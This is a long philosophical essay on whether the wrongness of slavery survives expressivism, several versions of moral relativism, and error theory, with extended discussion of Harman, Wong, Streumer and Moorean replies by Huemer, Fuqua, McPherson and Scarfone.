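Expressivists disagree about whether either side of a moral dispute is mistaken. Ayer denied it, but Blackburn thinks that if we have made up our minds about something, we should say that people who disagree are wrong. He dismisses the relativist who tells both sides that they have their own truth, because the relativist has only avoided saying what *he* thinks. But when Blackburn calls the slaveholder mistaken, he is taking a side against him, and his view provides no neutral fact to settle the dispute.

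Certainty seems at first to be the smallest problem for expressivism, since an expressivist can oppose slavery as firmly as anyone. Unlike error theory, expressivism gives him no reason to find the judgement that slavery is wrong less credible. But he cannot treat his certainty as a sign that he has detected a moral fact. Ayer said that when moralists claim to "know" that they are right, the claim is "of purely psychological interest", because their opponents may also feel that they know they are right.

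## Relativism: slavery is wrong by a moral framework

Moral relativists agree with error theorists that nothing is wrong absolutely, but they don't think that people who condemn slavery are saying something untrue. A train can be moving relative to the track and at rest relative to its passengers, and it makes no sense to ask which it is *really* doing. Relativists think that slavery can likewise be wrong by one moral framework and permissible by another, and that no framework is uniquely correct. The claim that slavery is wrong is true by the framework most people accept today.

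### Disagreement, relative truth and tolerance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes three meanings of relativism. The first is the observation that moral opinions differ deeply between societies, as they did about slavery between ancient Athens and Victorian London. The second is the thesis that moral judgements are true only relative to the standards of some group. The third is the moral precept that we should tolerate, or at least not judge, people whose standards differ from ours.

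Disagreement alone does not make moral truth relative, because Athens may have been mistaken. A relativist has to add that some moral disagreements would survive even if both sides were reasonable and well informed. Even then, an error theorist can say that neither side is right, and a sceptic can say that nobody can know which side is. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, the relativist J. David Velleman rests his case on the observations that people have lived by incompatible moral norms and that nobody has shown any one set of norms to be universally valid. He accepts that these observations do not prove that there is no universally valid morality.

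Relative truth doesn't imply disagreement either. In *Answering Moral Skepticism*, Kagan imagines that all actual societies accept the same moral code. A relativist would say that moral judgements would still be true only in relation to that code, and that people could have had a different one.

Neither relativism nor the fact that planters and abolitionists disagreed settles whether to leave planters alone. If moral truth is relative, "we should leave slaveholders alone" is true by some frameworks and false by others, such as John Brown's. People can also reject relativism and still believe in tolerance, for instance if they think, like Locke or Mill, that there are good arguments for tolerance that apply to everyone.

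David Wong, another relativist, once proposed connecting relativism with tolerance through the moral premise that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. If relativism is true, we can justify interference to fewer people, so we must tolerate more. But this premise gives a slaveholder little protection, because he also interferes with the people he owns and could hardly justify it to them.

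Adding a universal rule of tolerance to relativism makes it inconsistent, because it then holds both that there are no universal moral principles and that everyone ought to follow the principles of their own group. Gilbert Harman, the American philosopher who did most to defend relativism in recent decades, complained that critics often define it this way so that they can refute it.

### Harman's analogy with motion

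Harman gave his best-known formula in a 1996 book with Judith Jarvis Thomson, and Stephen Stich quotes it in *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?* According to the formula, "it would be morally wrong of P to D" is shorthand for a longer judgement that begins "in relation to moral framework M". So someone who says that it would be wrong of a planter to sell a child has left out the moral framework, just as someone who calls a man tall has left out the comparison. The same person may be tall for a man but short for a basketball player, and is neither tall nor short without a comparison.

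In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman says that relativism is first a claim about the world and only then a claim about language. Wrongness, like motion, is always relative and never absolute. Whether ordinary judgements about either are true is a further question. People who believed in absolute motion were still responding, whether they knew it or not, to how things moved relative to some obvious background, and Harman thinks it sensible to call their judgements true when they got this right. He treats moral judgements the same way. If someone believes that slavery is absolutely wrong, his judgement that it is wrong still counts as true as long as his own framework condemns it.

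Error theorists can agree with all of this except the last step. Harman considers the suggestion that an absolutist's moral judgements are all untrue. He replies that none of them corresponds to an absolute moral fact, but some fit the speaker's framework. The two sides then disagree only about which of these properties should be called "true". Finlay and Joyce had the same dispute, and Harman takes Finlay's side.

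In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), Harman allows that many people use moral words on the assumption that the same principles bind everyone. He recommends keeping the word "wrong" but changing its usage, as Einstein did with "simultaneous" and "mass" after finding that physicists had used them on a false assumption.

Stich doubts that the view is clear enough to assess. In one version of it, moral frameworks are neither true nor false. But on the minimal theory of truth, anyone whose framework includes the judgement that slavery is wrong has to call that part of the framework true.

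Harman replies that we cannot treat "true" in this way when a claim is relative. If Jack says "I am sick", the truth of his remark doesn't depend on whether Harman is sick. If Jill says from Saturn that Harman is moving, she can be right even though he isn't moving relative to anything near him. Similarly, a relativist can accept that a planter's claim "slavery is not wrong" was true without concluding that slavery is not wrong.

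### Inner judgements and two slave societies

Harman's earliest defence of relativism, "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), applied it only to what he called inner judgements. These are judgements that someone ought or ought not to have done something, or that it was right or wrong *of him* to do it. He thought such judgements imply that the agent has reasons to act as the speaker recommends, and that speaker, audience and agent share the motives behind those reasons. Judgements that a man is evil or an institution unjust are not inner judgements, and Harman left open whether they are relative.

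Harman supported the distinction with examples. Suppose that intelligent beings arrive from space and don't care at all whether they hurt us. We would fight them, but Harman found it odd to say that it was wrong of them to attack. He also found it odd to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews. He thought the words sounded too weak, but not because the crime was so enormous. Stalin's killings were enormous too, but it sounds less odd to say that Stalin ought not to have done it if we imagine that he agonised over them and thought the alternative even worse. On Harman's account, Hitler had shown that the considerations behind our judgement could not move him.

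Harman thought the shared motives come from an implicit agreement, in which each member of a group intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to as well. He thought this explained why most people consider it worse to harm someone than to fail to help him. Rich and poor both gain if nobody harms anybody, but the rich would lose from a strong duty to help, so people of unequal power would settle on a weaker one. One might expect a morality bargained between unequals to treat slaves badly, and Harman discusses two imaginary societies with hereditary slavery.

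In one case, everybody accepts slavery, including the slaves, but other parts of their moral agreement count against it. They miss the conflict because they believe a myth, perhaps that slaves are less than human. The owners ought to free their slaves under the agreement they already have, and we can say it is wrong of them not to.

In the other society, nothing in the agreement counts against slavery, even when everyone knows the facts. We can still call that society unjust and say that slavery ought not to exist there. But Harman thinks it would be inappropriate to say that it was morally wrong of the owners to own slaves, because the principles we would appeal to are not theirs.

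Harman doubts that there could easily be such a society, since it is arbitrary to treat people differently according to whether they were born slave or free, and people feel some pressure to make their principles coherent. But habit and self-interest might outweigh this pressure. If slaves organise and threaten to rebel, their owners have a reason to accept a new agreement that includes them. On Harman's view, slaveholders may therefore have no moral obligations to the people they own until those people become dangerous.

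Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, argues that Harman has mistaken a pointless remark for a senseless one. Harman had described a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, whose job is to kill a bank manager called Ortcutt and who would laugh at any moral objection, and had called it a misuse of language to say that this man ought not to kill Ortcutt. Telling a car that it ought not to have hit a pedestrian would certainly be senseless. But if someone tells the gangster that he ought to get on with the job, he understands and agrees, and if that sentence makes sense, so does its negation. We can also tell a third person, who respects our opinion and is wavering, that the gangster ought not to do it.

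Lomasky seems right about this. An abolitionist who told a meeting in Boston that it was wrong of the planters to own slaves was making sense, even if no planter would have listened.

In 1978 Harman gave an argument that does not depend on what sounds odd. Its premise is that a moral demand applies to someone only if he accepts it, or fails to accept it because of ignorance, bad reasoning or some mental defect. He defended this premise by claiming that a person under a moral demand has a compelling reason to comply, and that a person's reasons depend on where his own reasoning could lead him. Robust realists and error theorists both reject this account of moral demands. Harman's restriction is therefore no more secure than his view of reasons, which he assumed without argument in 1975.

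Wong's later view, pluralistic relativism, limits which moral frameworks can be correct. Wong thinks that morality functions to promote cooperation and help individuals flourish, and that only some moralities can do this, given human nature. For example, an adequate morality has to include reciprocity, because people are partly self-interested and need to cooperate. Several moralities meet these conditions, some giving more weight to community and others to individual rights, so there is more than one true morality.

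A code that permits people to buy and sell one another does not seem to be an adequate morality, since it takes the slave's labour without proportionate return and does little for his flourishing. If every adequate morality forbids slavery, Wong can condemn it almost as a realist would. This depends on how demanding the conditions for adequacy are and whether they protect everyone. A defender of slavery would say that his society cooperated well enough to meet them.

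### A planter in 1850 and a speaker today

A relativist has to say *whose* framework makes a moral judgement true. Tilley (2000), in *Cultural Relativism*, distinguishes the culture of the person who performs an action from the culture of the person who makes a judgement about it. More recent relativists add the framework of whoever is considering whether the judgement is true. Three versions result:

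- *Speaker relativism*: the framework of the person making the judgement counts.
- *Agent relativism*: the framework of the people whose actions the judgement is about counts.
- *Assessor relativism*: the framework of whoever assesses the judgement counts, whether or not he made it.

(The names vary. Tilley calls speaker relativism "appraiser relativism", and many philosophers of language call it "contextualism" and keep the word "relativism" for the assessor version.)

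A speaker today affirms the sentence "slavery in Carolina in 1850 was wrong", and a planter of 1850 denies it. Suppose today's framework forbids slavery and the planters' framework permits it.

| Version | Speaker today, who affirms it | Planter, who denies it | Do they contradict each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker relativism | Speaks truly, by his own framework | Speaks truly, by his own framework | No |
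| Agent relativism | Speaks falsely, by the planters' framework | Speaks truly, by the planters' framework | Yes, and the planter is right |
| Assessor relativism, when the speaker today assesses both | Speaks truly | Speaks falsely | Yes |
| Assessor relativism, when the planter assesses both | Speaks falsely | Speaks truly | Yes |

The first row assumes that the framework is part of what each person says, so the sentence means "wrong by my standards". Some speaker relativists instead hold that one person affirms what the other denies, but its truth depends on who says it. They would answer "yes" in the last column and add that both people still speak truly.

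Agent relativism gives the verdict most people will find hardest to accept. It also depends on treating the planters' framework as the relevant one, although the enslaved people of Carolina lived under the same laws and hardly shared it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this difficulty for relativists generally. People belong to several groups at once, the choice between these groups is morally significant, and standards that a few powerful members have imposed on everyone else do not obviously have authority.

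Harman's verdict doesn't fit the table. In 1978 he wrote that judging an agent by a morality the agent does not accept is always a misuse of language. If the planters' morality contained nothing against slavery, the speaker today should not say that it was wrong of them to own slaves, though he could say that slavery in Carolina was unjust. If the planters shared enough of our principles, as people in Harman's first society do, the speaker could say both.

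### Whether anything goes

The philosopher W. T. Stace gave a classic statement of the complaint against relativism in 1937. If we believe that "any one moral standard is as good as any other", he wrote, we will tolerate widow-burning, human sacrifice, slavery and torture, since some moral code has approved of each.

Relativists need not believe that all moral standards are equally good. To call two standards equally good is to evaluate them, and relativists think we can evaluate standards only from within a framework. Within ours, a code that forbids slavery is better than one that permits it. *The Way Things Go* gives the more general reply that relativism is a view about what is going on when people call things right or wrong, not about which things are acceptable.

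The paper defends only assessor relativism in this way. An assessor relativist who condemns slavery has to call the planter's defence of it false, because he judges that defence by his own framework. A speaker relativist has to call the defence true, and according to the paper this forces him to suspend judgement about slavery.

Stace's complaint seems too harsh on speaker relativists. If a planter says "slavery is not wrong" and means that slavery does not violate *his* standards, we can agree that it doesn't and still condemn slavery by ours. We can also campaign against it, as people campaign against practices they admit are legal. The complaint does apply to agent relativism. On that view, if the planters' framework really permitted slavery, it was not wrong of them to practise it, and our disapproval makes no difference.

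### Whether the planter and his critic disagree

A speaker relativist has more trouble explaining what the two sides were arguing about. On this view, as on Finlay's, people with different standards do not contradict each other, so each side could accept what the other says. Harman credits this objection to Charles Stevenson, who thought such theories turn real moral disputes into "pseudo-issues".

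Harman, like Finlay, answers that people who argue about morality usually presuppose a shared framework. But if they discover that their frameworks differ, then on Harman's view they have been talking past each other and should stop speaking as if they hadn't. Most people would say that their disagreement is deepest in this situation.

Other relativists look for the conflict in attitudes. The abolitionist wants slavery to end and the planter wants it to continue, and they can't both get what they want. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, distinguishes disagreement over what to do from disagreement in content, in which two people believe things that cannot both be true. Speaker relativists can easily say that the planter and the abolitionist disagree over what to do. That disagreement explains why they fought, but it does not make either of them mistaken, so it does not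 support the claim of conflict.

Dogramaci is unsure whether very distant communities disagree in content. Perhaps an Aztec who called a human sacrifice "permissible" was using a different concept from ours. Dogramaci is defending realism, and if he is right about such cases, they do not support relativism. When two people use different concepts, we need not say that a single judgement is true for one and false for the other, and torture can still be simply wrong in our sense of the word. It would be harder to argue that a planter and an abolitionist in 1850 were using different concepts, since they shared a language and often a scripture, and each worked hard to refute the other.

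Assessor relativists account for the disagreement better, because on their view the abolitionist affirms the same proposition that the planter denies, namely that slavery is wrong. Anyone judging the dispute, from any framework, must therefore say that at most one of them is right. But the planter, judging from his own framework, will say that he is right and the abolitionist is wrong.

John MacFarlane, a leading assessor relativist, distinguishes two ways conflicting judgements might both be accurate, which shows how much disagreement assessor relativism recovers. Two judgements have *joint accuracy* if both are accurate when assessed from a single standpoint. They have *joint reflexive accuracy* if each is accurate when assessed from its own holder's standpoint. Assessor relativism rules out the first but allows the second, whereas realists rule out both. A relativist can therefore sincerely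 say that the planter is mistaken, but he also has to accept that the planter's judgement is accurate when assessed from the planter's own standpoint.

### Slavery by the framework we actually have

Relativism seems to make independence false. If slavery is wrong only relative to a framework, it would apparently stop being wrong if everyone came to accept a framework that permits it. Kagan points out that moral principles are contingent for a relativist, whereas many people think basic moral truths must hold in every possible world.

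A speaker relativist can keep independence by fixing the framework to the one the speaker actually has. If everyone else were seven feet tall, a man of six foot four would be short for that population but still tall by our current standard. Similarly, we can judge an imagined world in which everyone approves of slavery by its inhabitants' framework or by ours. If "wrong" refers to our actual framework, slavery is wrong in that world too. Expressivists make a similar move when they condemn the imagined world by their present attitudes.

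An assessor relativist can use the actual framework of whoever is assessing the claim, but an agent relativist must use the standards of the people in the imagined world.

This answers part of Kagan's complaint. We might not have had a framework that condemns slavery, but what our framework condemns does not vary from one imagined world to another. But the planter can hold his own framework fixed in the same way. He can say that slavery would be permissible even if everyone came to disapprove of it, and a speaker relativist has to agree that this is true when the planter says it. So the relativist can affirm independence, but doing so gives him no advantage over the slaveholder.

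### Borrowing the quasi-realists' moves

Bart Streumer, who argues for an error theory about all normative properties, has tried to show that relativists can adopt the quasi-realists' whole strategy. In *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, Streumer (2025) discusses reductive realists, who think that wrongness exists and is a descriptive property. Critics often accuse them of relativism. He begins with the version of reductive realism that seems to deserve this accusation most, on which "is wrong" ascribes the property of being disapproved of by the speaker.

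That version appears to conflict with three beliefs people hold about morality: that we can be mistaken about what is wrong, that when two people disagree at least one of them is mistaken, and that what is wrong would still have been wrong if we had not thought so. Quasi-realists treat such beliefs as attitudes. On their view, to say that slavery would still have been wrong if we had not thought so is to express disapproval of practising slavery in circumstances where we do not disapprove of it.

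Reductive realists think that moral sentences describe things, so they can say that "slavery would still have been wrong" ascribes a property to slavery rather than *expressing* this attitude. The property is that of being such that the speaker disapproves of practising slavery in those circumstances. Most of us do disapprove, so slavery has the property and the sentence is true. Streumer treats the possibility of error in the same way. On his account, saying that we could be mistaken about slavery ascribes to it a property that it has if we approve of being willing to revise our attitude to it when we learn something new.

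He explains disagreement by taking the "user" of the words to be the person who assesses the judgement. The abolitionist then counts her own judgement as true and the planter's as false, and the planter does the reverse, which is how people behave when they disagree. This is a form of assessor relativism, and its holders can say almost everything a robust realist says.

Streumer thinks relativism has two advantages over quasi-realism. It doesn't need a minimal theory of truth, because moral sentences already express beliefs about properties. It also faces much less of the Frege-Geach problem, since "slavery is wrong" can mean the same thing after "if" as it does on its own.

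Streumer then imagines two communities with the same attitudes and moral opinions. In one, moral words work as quasi-realists think, and in the other, as his reductive realists think. If asked why slavery is wrong, people in both communities would describe what it does to the enslaved, and nobody would say that it is wrong because we disapprove of it. Streumer doubts that anyone could find out which community they lived in, and suggests that the difference may not matter. Both theories make moral truth depend on a perspective and make this hard to notice from inside that perspective.

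The argument is only that if quasi-realist moves rescue expressivists from the charge of relativism, they rescue reductive realists too. Streumer points out that robust realists can instead conclude that, because these moves make even an openly relativist theory sound objective, they are suspect whoever makes them. This objection has some force, since it is hard to believe that "I might be wrong about slavery" ascribes to slavery a property that it has because I approve of keeping an open mind. Streumer replies that a property need not resemble the words that pick it out, and that quasi-realism also sounds strange to students when they first meet it. But someone who thinks he might be wrong about slavery usually wants to know whether he *is* wrong, and his approval of open-mindedness doesn't bear on that.

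### The five claims, version by version

Harman's and Wong's positions do not fit neatly into any one of the three versions. Harman's inner judgements do not apply to slaveholders who did not share the relevant principles, though he can still judge that slavery was unjust. Wong can keep all five claims about slavery if every adequate morality forbids it.

| Claim | Speaker relativism | Agent relativism | Assessor relativism |
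|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | "Slavery is wrong" is true when the speaker's framework condemns slavery. | It is true of some societies and may be false of others. | It is true as we assess it. |
| Reach | Our framework condemns what slaveholders did, whatever they thought of it. | Slaveholders did wrong only if their own framework condemned slavery. | As we assess it, slaveholders did wrong. |
| Independence | It holds if "wrong" refers to the framework the speaker actually has. | It fails, unless the imagined society's deeper principles condemn what everyone there approves of. | It holds if the assessor uses the framework he actually has. |
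| Conflict | People with different frameworks need not contradict each other. | They contradict each other, but the defender of slavery may be right. | They contradict each other, and each is mistaken as the other assesses him. |
| Certainty | We can be as sure as we are of what our own framework implies. | We can be sure about Carolina only if we know what its framework implied. | We can be as sure as we are of what our own framework implies. |

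Agent relativism fits the ordinary conviction worst. It makes the wrongness of slavery in Carolina depend partly on what the planters' principles implied. Historians would have to find that out, but hardly anyone withholds judgment until they do. Speaker and assessor relativists can be entirely certain that slavery is wrong, because our framework very clearly condemns it. But the planter could be just as certain that his framework permitted it, and a relativist has no neutral standard for saying that only one of them was entitled to be sure.

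## Whether certainty that slavery is wrong refutes error theory

Few people who reject error theory have found a mistake in Mackie's argument, or in Olson's or Streumer's. They reject the theory because they are sure that slavery is wrong and the theory implies that it isn't. Their argument is short:

1. If error theory is true, slavery is not wrong.
2. Slavery is wrong.
3. So error theory is false.

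Error theorists accept the first premise, provided that "not wrong" doesn't mean "permissible". The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is over whether anyone replying to an error theorist may simply assert that slavery is wrong.

This is the Moorean argument, named after the English philosopher G. E. Moore. Its defenders usually pick moral claims that nobody has ever disputed, such as that torturing children for fun is wrong. Slavery is a harder case, because many people have defended it.

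### Moore's hands and Zeno's paradox

In 1939 Moore claimed to prove that there is an external world by holding up his hands. Here is one hand, he said, and here is another. If there were no external world, he would not have hands, so the external world exists. He did not say where the sceptics' arguments went wrong.

He explained his method better in a reply to Bertrand Russell, which Fuqua (2021), in *Ethical Mooreanism*, quotes. Russell had argued that Moore could not know for certain that the thing in front of him was a pencil. Moore counted four assumptions in Russell's argument:

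- Moore does not know immediately that it is a pencil.
- This does not follow logically from anything he does know immediately.
- If so, his belief must rest on an argument from analogy or induction.
- Nothing that rests on such an argument is certain knowledge.

It seemed to Moore more certain that he knew it was a pencil than that any one of these assumptions was true, "let alone all four".

The same method looks sensible when applied to Zeno's paradox. Zeno argued that anything that moves must cross infinitely many stretches of space, that nothing can perform infinitely many tasks, and that therefore nothing moves. Sampson points out in *Moorean Arguments Against the Error Theory* that most of us cannot say exactly where this argument goes wrong, but we are not being dogmatic when we go on believing in motion. It is much more credible that cars move than that both of Zeno's abstract premises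 are true.

These comparisons should use credibility, which is how confident someone ought to be, rather than credence, which is how confident he is. If credence were enough, a stubborn person could refute any argument by refusing to change his mind. Sampson thinks that we are surer of motion than of Zeno's premises because we ought to be, and that Moore's own presentation obscured this. The word "certain" can refer to either credibility or credence. McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, suspects that this ambiguity makes the moral version seem sure to succeed, since nobody doubts that people are extremely confident of some moral judgements. McPherson also notes that Moore, a convinced moral realist, never argued this way in ethics and put no moral claims on his list of common-sense truths.

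### Whether the argument begs the question

An error theorist will object that he denies that slavery is wrong, so nobody can use that claim as a premise against him. Michael Huemer answers this objection in *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), while discussing nihilism, his name for the view that nothing is good, bad, right or wrong. He compares two arguments. The nihilist argues that good and bad would have to motivate every rational being, that nothing could do this, and that good and bad therefore do not exist. The realist argues that a nuclear war would be bad, that good and bad therefore exist, and that one of the nihilist's premises must be false. Each argument starts from premises that together contradict the other's conclusion. If the realist begs the question, so does the nihilist, regardless of who argued first.

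Both arguments are valid, so Huemer thinks we should prefer the one with the more plausible premises. Sampson adds that every chain of argument must start from premises supported only by their own plausibility. A Moorean invites error theorists to compare their starting premises with his.

This is a good answer to the charge of begging the question, but it shows only that the comparison is fair. One might ask for a theory of plausibility that ranks the two sets of premises. Sampson thinks Mooreans do not have to provide one, because any decent theory of plausibility would have to treat claims like "cars move" as paradigms of what is plausible. That seems right about cars, but error theorists will deny that moral claims are also paradigms, and Sampson can respond only by appealing to how plausible those claims seem.

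### A worked example

Suppose an argument for error theory has four independent premises, each deserving a credence of 0.9. The probability that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Taken alone, the argument makes error theory more likely than not.

Now suppose the same person gives a credence of 0.99 to the claim that slavery is wrong. This claim and the four premises cannot all be true, so his credence in the claim and his credence in the four premises together should add up to no more than 1. But the two credences, 0.99 and 0.66, add up to 1.65. Once he notices the conflict, he has to lower at least one of them.

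A simple way to do this is to treat all five claims as independent to begin with, strike out the one combination that has turned out to be impossible, in which all five are true, and rescale the remaining combinations so that they add up to 1. He ends up with these credences:

- 0.97 that slavery is wrong
- 0.02 that all four premises are true
- 0.71 in each of the four premises taken singly

So a Moorean can reject an argument without knowing which premise is false. He thinks each premise is probably true but is nearly sure that at least one is false. A second, separate argument of the same strength would lower his confidence that slavery is wrong only to 0.92.

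All this depends on the initial confidence of 0.99. If the judgement that slavery is wrong deserved only about 0.74 at the outset, he would finish with roughly even odds. Error theorists can therefore succeed either by finding much better premises or by showing that the moral judgement deserves far less confidence than people give it. Most recent replies to the Moorean argument attempt the latter.

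### The case for the moral version

Huemer holds that the more obvious something seems, the stronger the initial justification for believing it. "Enjoyment is better than excruciating pain" seems to him far more obvious than "it is impossible for anything to be intrinsically motivating". To justify his position, a nihilist would need premises more plausible than *any* moral judgement, and some moral judgements are about as plausible as anything is. Huemer also thinks philosophers too often lay down an abstract principle about what cannot exist and then explain away every apparent counterexample. He would weigh both principles and cases, and settle conflicts in favour of whatever seems most obvious.

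Sampson compares moral claims with the premises that particular error theorists rely on. Olson's argument depends on the claim that irreducibly normative favouring is queer. Olson calls this claim "metaphysical bedrock", but many philosophers reject it. Streumer's argument depends on his principle about properties, to which philosophers have been proposing counterexamples for fifty years. By contrast, nearly everyone accepts that it is wrong to stab someone for interrupting you, including, at first sight, every error theorist Sampson has met. Sampson counts this agreement as evidence in its own right, since widespread disagreement among competent people is usually a reason to be less confident.

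Fuqua argues that some moral claims, such as that recreational genocide is wrong, have the same standing as "I have hands". He finds five similarities between the two. Both are extremely plausible from the start, and neither requires expertise. People normally believe both without inferring them from anything else, and nearly everyone who considers them agrees. Both are also so obvious that people take them for granted and would find it absurd to hear either denied.

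"Slavery is wrong" does well on this test today, but its weak point is agreement. Nearly everyone who considers the claim now accepts it, but Fuqua says that wide acceptance within one culture is not enough to give a claim this standing. A defender of the argument could retreat to a claim with a better record of agreement, such as the one about genocide. That claim alone, if true, would make error theory false, but the argument would no longer show that people are entitled to their certainty about slavery.

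Fuqua also says that the Moorean argument targets only people who deny that there are moral truths or that anyone knows them. He thinks that most theories that allow moral knowledge are compatible with it, including some non-realist ones, and that realists must defend realism in other ways. A relativist can therefore use the argument against an error theorist as readily as Enoch can.

### McPherson's five indicators

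Moore asked how we are to decide which of two things it is rational to be most certain of. He seems to have thought there was nothing more to say, but McPherson treats it as a real question. Our confidence in a claim is some evidence that we have good grounds for it, but wishful thinking can also make people confident, so we should look for other indirect evidence too. McPherson gives the example of two friends who add up a restaurant bill and get different totals. If both know that one of them is much better at arithmetic, they can reasonably accept her total without checking the sums.

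He proposes five indicators of how well supported a claim is, and thinks they explain why Moore's argument about his hands is so appealing. His example of a moral claim is that torturing innocent children just for fun is wrong.

| Indicator | "I have hands" | "Torturing children for fun is wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Extremely high | Extremely high |
| Agreement among non-philosophers | Nearly everyone agrees, and hardly anyone doubts that there is an external world. | Nearly everyone agrees, but error theory appeals to many people who have never studied philosophy. |
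| Size of the revision | Doubting the external world would unsettle beliefs about almost everything. | Error theory would overturn moral beliefs and leave nearly all others in place. |
| Fit with our best methods of inquiry | Doubting the external world would undermine perception and science. | Error theory leaves both alone. |
| Exposure to debunking | Slight | Considerable |

On agreement, McPherson notes that teachers of ethics meet plenty of students who already believe something like error theory and think of it as facing facts. He adds that moral opinions in general are highly controversial, so it might be an accident that people agree slavery is wrong.

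McPherson uses slavery to compare how much we would have to revise our beliefs if we accepted error theory or scepticism about the external world. If there were no external world, nobody would know that slavery in the American South was wrong, because nobody would know that it had existed. Scepticism about the external world therefore removes much of our moral knowledge along with everything else, whereas error theory removes hardly any of our non-moral knowledge.

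Exposure to debunking matters most to McPherson. A debunking explanation accounts for why a belief seems credible without supposing that it is true. Someone who wanted to refute an error theory about beauty would be foolish to use the premise "I am very beautiful", because people tend to overrate themselves. "Some sunsets are beautiful" would not have that problem. McPherson thinks moral judgements are exposed to many such explanations. Disgust affects them, and so does self-interest, as when a union leader joins management and his principles change. Powerful people also have an interest in what everyone else thinks is right. McPherson thinks the credibility of several of these explanations is reason enough to trust moral judgements somewhat less, though he does not claim that any of them is correct.

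Self-interest and the influence of the powerful explain a planter's approval of slavery much better than they explain our condemnation of it, since few of us stand to profit either way. But condemning slavery requires no sacrifice from most people today, and everyone around them expects it. A sceptic could attribute part of our certainty to that.

### The brick and the table

McPherson needs to show that falling short of Moore's claim to have hands is a serious defect, and he does so with two arguments of the same form that fail. In one, a man has just heard that, according to physics, a brick is mostly empty space. He raps the brick with his knuckles, announces that there is no empty space in it, and concludes that the physicists are mistaken. He is very confident, and everyone he knows would have agreed with him. But accepting the physics would require him to change only his beliefs about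 solidity, the physicists have the better method, and his mistake is easy to explain. He confused being solid with having no visible holes.

The example also shows that no claim is inherently immune to refutation. Before anyone had good evidence about atoms, the solidity of a brick might have been a good reason to reject a poorly supported metaphysical claim.

But error theorists have no experiments to support their view, so the brick is a poor analogy for their dispute with Mooreans. Fuqua allows for this difference, because he thinks common-sense claims are safe from purely philosophical arguments but not from scientific ones.

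McPherson's other example is closer. Some metaphysicians argue that nothing has parts, so there are no tables, only tiny partless things arranged in the shape of tables. Someone replies by pointing to a table and noting that its legs come off. McPherson finds this reply unsatisfying. Accepting the metaphysicians' view would require us to change a great many beliefs, but all in the same simple way, and it would leave science largely unchanged. We may also be confident only that there is a table here rather than a disguised Martian or nothing at all, and the metaphysicians agree with that. McPherson admits that some people think the reply succeeds. If they are right, his indicators are more favorable to the moral argument than he believes.

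McPherson has a similar doubt about his own moral certainty. Perhaps he is sure only that torturing children is wrong *rather than* all right, or that if anything is wrong, torturing children is. Error theorists can accept both. The same may be true of slavery. When people say they are certain that it is wrong, the alternative they have in mind is nearly always that it is acceptable, and error theorists reject that too. This is the most interesting objection in McPherson's paper, because it allows people to be right about what they are surest of even if error theory is true. But it cannot explain all of their confidence. Most people who are told that slavery is neither wrong nor permissible feel that this conflicts with their conviction.

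Fuqua answers McPherson's comparisons with mixed success. He is right that hardly any claim is more widely accepted than the one about genocide. He also argues that losing all moral beliefs would be an enormous change, since people rely on them in punishing, praising and running their lives. But McPherson had already said this, and claimed only that losing belief in the external world would be a greater change. Fuqua's best point is that debunking may spread beyond morality. Various philosophers have argued that if evolution discredits our moral beliefs, it also discredits mathematics, science or philosophy itself. If any of them is right, an error theorist who relies on evolution cannot claim to leave our best methods of inquiry intact.

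McPherson says his indicators are comparative, but he spends most of his paper comparing the moral premise with Moore's premise that he has hands. Error theorists need the moral premise to compare badly with their own premises. People are much more confident that slavery is wrong than that irreducibly normative favouring is queer, and they agree about it much more. So the moral version of Moore's argument can be weaker than the original and still be strong enough to refute error theory. McPherson leaves room for this by allowing that Moorean arguments in ethics may defeat weaker challenges. He also thinks there are good direct replies to the usual arguments for error theory.

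### Reflective equilibrium

Huemer also defends the comparison by appealing to the method of reflective equilibrium. He thinks we should look for the coherent set of beliefs that stays closest to how things seem, giving more weight to what seems more obvious. He considers it highly unlikely that this method could lead to nihilism, because a nihilist has to reject every moral belief.

McPherson replies that this depends on how one understands the method. John Rawls, who made it famous, wanted people to consider all the reasonable arguments for and against each moral view before settling on one. If the method is to believe whatever we *would* believe after doing so, we would probably go on condemning torture and slavery. But people respond badly to good arguments. Many keep committing the gambler's fallacy after someone has explained it to them, and on this reading they should go on committing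 it. If the method is instead to believe whatever we *ought* to believe after hearing all the arguments, it is sensible advice but does not help Huemer, since he and the nihilist disagree about whether we ought to go on believing that slavery is wrong.

McPherson draws a comparison with a devoted believer in astrology. Nothing would change his mind, and he could not accept the case against astrology without giving up all his astrological beliefs. Neither point is a defence of astrology, so moral beliefs cannot be safe merely because error theorists ask us to give up all of them. Huemer can still say that the case against astrology is very strong and the case against morality is not, but to show this he has to examine the arguments for error theory.

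### Presumptions and replies

Scarfone, in *Using and Abusing Moorean Arguments*, thinks that Mooreans use one kind of support where they need another. We may believe what appears to be true until we learn something to the contrary. Scarfone calls this presumptive support and compares it to the presumption of innocence. A defendant does not have to prove anything at the start of a trial. But once the prosecution has presented evidence of guilt, the defendant's lawyer cannot answer it by reminding the court that everyone is innocent until proven guilty. The lawyer needs what Scarfone calls dialogical support, which a claim has only if it stands up to the arguments actually made against it.

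"Slavery is wrong" has presumptive support, because slavery certainly appears to be wrong. An error theorist then argues that this appearance is misleading. Scarfone holds that a Moorean who replies "but slavery *is* wrong" merely repeats the presumption.

Scarfone thinks the same reasoning does not rescue Zeno. Error theorists usually explain how people came to make the mistake. Mackie, for example, thought that we project our attitudes onto the world, as we do when we feel disgust at an insect and conclude that the insect itself is disgusting. Zeno, by contrast, had no account of why everyone wrongly believes that things move.

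This relies heavily on having an explanation. A follower of Zeno could easily supply one. He could point out that people see movement when a cinema shows them a rapid series of still pictures, and suggest that all apparent movement is like this. Yet hardly anyone would then doubt that cars move. An explanation of our supposed error gives us reason to doubt a belief only if we have some independent reason to think that the belief is false, or that we would hold it whether or not it was true.

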